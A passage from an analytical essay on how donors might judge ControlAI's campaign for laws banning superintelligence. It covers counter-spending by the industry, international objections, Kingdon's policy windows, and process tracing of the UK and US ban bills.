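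Their critics point out that the rich and the middle class usually want the same thing, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes count. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the same proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time. This weakens the claim that average citizens have no influence, but popular changes still often fail. A bill in Washington has to get through every stage, so its opponents can block it by winning at just one.

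#### Money on the other side

ControlAI expects little organised opposition because almost nobody wants to die. But a company can oppose a ban without defending extinction, for example by raising concerns about jobs, medicine or competition with China.

Opponents have begun to spend on a scale that the campaigners can't match. Wilkins (2026), in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*, describes Leading the Future, a political fund associated with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its $100 million is twice the yearly budget ControlAI hopes for and more than twelve times the most the Future of Life Institute said it might spend on its adverts. The fund is reportedly paying for a campaign by Build American AI, whose other backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The group is running adverts in several states that promote data centres as a source of good jobs.

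These adverts concern data centres, so their cost isn't money spent against a ban on superintelligence. They do show that parts of the industry will pay to resist limits on building AI, and the same fund could oppose Sanders's bill if it came close to passing. Money doesn't guarantee success, though. A survey in August, shortly before the campaign began, found that a record 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres near their homes. The industry is also divided. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for companies to slow development.

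#### Half-measures

A government under pressure can often satisfy a vague demand with a minor measure. ControlAI's British supporters asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, and a modest licensing law would do that. Only the minority of the 125 signatories who went on to back Sobel's bill would then have grounds to complain.

Ministers have not yet gone even that far. In July their priority was a "regulation for growth" bill, meant to help the country seize the opportunities of AI (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The narrower measures they were exploring in September might prove serious. If they resembled Sobel's kill-switch amendment, ControlAI would have helped to design a measure that falls short of a ban. That might be sensible, because a power to shut down data centres would be useful with or without a ban.

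#### The need for other countries

In the Lords debate on a moratorium, the most common objection was that other countries would not take part. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but expected the United States to obstruct one while Trump was president. Lord Markham was more worried that a one-sided moratorium might let North Korea or al-Qaeda build a superintelligence first. He said nuclear weapons had spread to North Korea even though enriching uranium takes large plants that other countries can observe, and he thought a superintelligence would be easier to hide.

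Three weeks earlier, Lord Goldsmith had pointed out that the narrow supply chain for advanced chips weakens that argument. China is a more plausible rival than al-Qaeda, which has no realistic way to obtain enough chips for today's methods.

Supporters of a moratorium cited earlier treaties. Hunt mentioned the ban on chemical weapons and a nuclear arms treaty from the Cold War. Lord Clement-Jones chose the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. He said that every country had signed it within two years, but about two dozen countries signed at first, and universal ratification took until 2009. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases the protocol restricted. Campaigners would offer specialised AI as the substitute for superintelligence, but companies that have told investors they will build superintelligence may not find that acceptable.

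### When an event opens a window

The obstacles can shift quickly after an accident or scandal. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the American government to study why some issues suddenly receive attention. He concluded that a new policy becomes possible when officials take a problem seriously, a worked-out proposal is available and the political situation is favourable, all at the same time. He called this a policy window. Windows usually close quickly, so advocates who already have a proposal have an advantage. They may have promoted it for years before attaching it to whichever problem is in the news.

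Much of what happened in September 2026 fits this account. The Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation gave officials a problem to address, and ControlAI had a bill ready. Miotti called the outcry over the resignation "a prime opportunity" for a ban. But Burnham's ministers and Trump did not want a ban, so the political conditions were not favourable.

An election could change that. When Sanders introduced his bill, he said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Several possible 2028 presidential candidates were already publishing proposals on AI. A bill that can't pass may still be useful to its sponsors because other politicians have to say what they think of it.

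If Kingdon is right that a law needs both an event and a prepared proposal, a donor learns little by asking which of them caused it. She can still ask whether the law would have been different, or passed later, without the campaign.

### Tracing a campaign's part in one bill

There is only one Sobel bill, so an evaluator cannot compare it with a randomly chosen control group. She can instead use what social scientists call process tracing, which means listing the possible explanations for the bill, working out what evidence each would have left, and looking for that evidence. Evidence is most useful when it is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others. For example, the bill appeared after a summer of alarming news, but this timing is weak evidence because a well-prepared campaign and a worried MP acting alone would both have chosen that moment.

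| Possible explanation | What it should have left behind | What the public record holds |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI wrote the text | A draft older than the bill, with the same wording | A draft that ControlAI published the day before, with almost identical wording |
| ControlAI persuaded Sobel to seek a ban | A briefing before he first took up the issue, and his own account of a change of mind | He is a ControlAI supporter who worked with the group on an earlier amendment |
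| Sobel would have sought a ban anyway | Evidence of his interest from before he met ControlAI | An article of December 2025, which may have come before or after he met the group |
| The incidents of summer 2026 prompted the bill | No plan for a ban before July | His article of December 2025 and ControlAI's stated plans of March 2026 |
| Labour's unkept promise prompted it | Other Labour politicians making the same complaint, and a bill for regulation | Complaints from several parties, but a bill for a ban |

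Strong evidence supports the first explanation. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the group wrote the draft with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, and that sympathetic lawmakers would soon introduce it. The bill's text supports this account, though campaigners have a motive to exaggerate. The opening purpose of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, to prohibit the "development, deployment, and operation" of superintelligence, reappears in the bill before Parliament with only one comma removed. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported on the draft on 7 September, a day before Sobel presented the bill.

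Earlier wording also suggests ControlAI's influence. Miotti has described superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The definition in Sobel's cybersecurity amendment uses the same words. In January, Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI and then spoke of systems capable of "compromising our national security and upending international stability".

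The timing rules out some versions of the fourth explanation. By Miotti's dates, Coxon resigned on the day Sobel introduced the bill, so the resignation can't have prompted it. The Hugging Face attack came before the bill, but ControlAI was already seeking national laws against superintelligence, and Miotti had written in March that 2026 would be the year to turn British support into "concrete policy change". The incidents may still have affected when Sobel acted and how many colleagues listened. In PoliticsHome, he justified the bill mainly with warnings from scientists and company heads that superintelligence could cause extinction.

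Choosing between the second and third explanations is much harder. ControlAI counts Sobel among its supporters, but that doesn't show when they first met or what he thought before then. ControlAI's claim that its work "led to" the two Lords debates is hard to assess for the same reason. Fairfax thanked the group, but he also told the House that he had first spoken about the subject in his twenties and had raised it again two years earlier. A peer would thank ControlAI for help with a speech whether it had changed his mind or he already agreed. Fairfax's three requests closely match ControlAI's demands, so the group probably influenced what he asked for, even if he had long been worried.

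The public record therefore supports the claim that ControlAI supplied the text of the first British bill to ban superintelligence and helped shape the debate before it. Without the group, Sobel might well have pressed for regulation, but he would have had to find someone else to draft a detailed ban. It is unclear whether he would have wanted a ban at all. An evaluator could ask ControlAI when it was first in contact with him and request earlier drafts with his comments. She could also ask Sobel which other subjects he had considered for a Ten Minute Rule bill. She should also interview people with no reason to flatter ControlAI, such as the officials who advised ministers to reject the bill.

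The letter from more than 70 parliamentarians needs the same scrutiny. Miotti stresses that it came three days after Coxon's warning, but organisers may have begun collecting signatures before then. If the first signatories agreed in August, the resignation can at most explain the later signatures.

There is less evidence that ControlAI influenced the government. Between November 2025 and July 2026, ministers said that existing rules and institutions were adequate and that they would not speculate about new laws. The first sign of change came in September, after the incidents, when the government explored narrower measures. This timing is what one would expect if the incidents worried officials, though the campaign could have helped them see the incidents as a matter for legislation. Internal advice to ministers might settle this, but governments rarely publish it while a policy is under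 discussion.

#### The same questions in Washington

Sanders's bill looks less like ControlAI's work because it differs on an important point from the draft the group shared with congressional offices. Miotti says that draft would let other AI development continue, whereas Sanders and Casar would pause all advanced AI.

Other campaigners' influence is easier to trace. Bernie Sanders's press release of March 2026 mentions the open letter of 2023, and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had briefed him. His Senate office's September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies instead on frightening news stories, and it attacks "AI oligarchs". Sanders has attacked oligarchs for most of his career. The campaigners probably gave him expert warnings to use in his case against powerful companies, and the summer's incidents then made a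 ban easier to propose. But he was interested before those incidents, since his March proposal already called for a halt to data centres.

#### Judging an organisation over time

Even careful tracing covers only one bill, and a campaign may look useless for years before circumstances change. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue that more effort in politics doesn't predictably bring better results. Opponents also adapt, so a tactic that worked once may fail the next time. Several groups usually work on the same issue, and each has reasons to claim credit for a success.

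Teles and Schmitt therefore recommend that donors judge organisations over the long term rather than judging single campaigns. Donors would ask whether a group notices changes in the political situation, adjusts its strategy and has earned the respect of allies and opponents. They would spread their money over several groups and expect many to fail, much as investors do.

This is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's belief in clear numbers that a new graduate can increase. A donor who judged the group by the number of bills introduced would have scored it zero in August 2026 and one in September. But most of the work behind that bill was done earlier, and its introduction barely changed the chance of a ban. Teles and Schmitt would give more weight to ControlAI's move from collecting signatures to drafting a law, and to its having the draft ready when MPs were paying attention.

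Their approach has its own weakness, because it relies on the evaluator's judgement and on reputation. People in politics may respect a group because it is well connected or pleasant to deal with, and a donor who already likes a group can find strategic skill in almost anything it does. Process tracing partly remedies this. An evaluator could repeat the exercise for ControlAI's next five bills and amendments, including those that made no progress, to see whether the group regularly changes what lawmakers propose or was lucky to find Alex Sobel.
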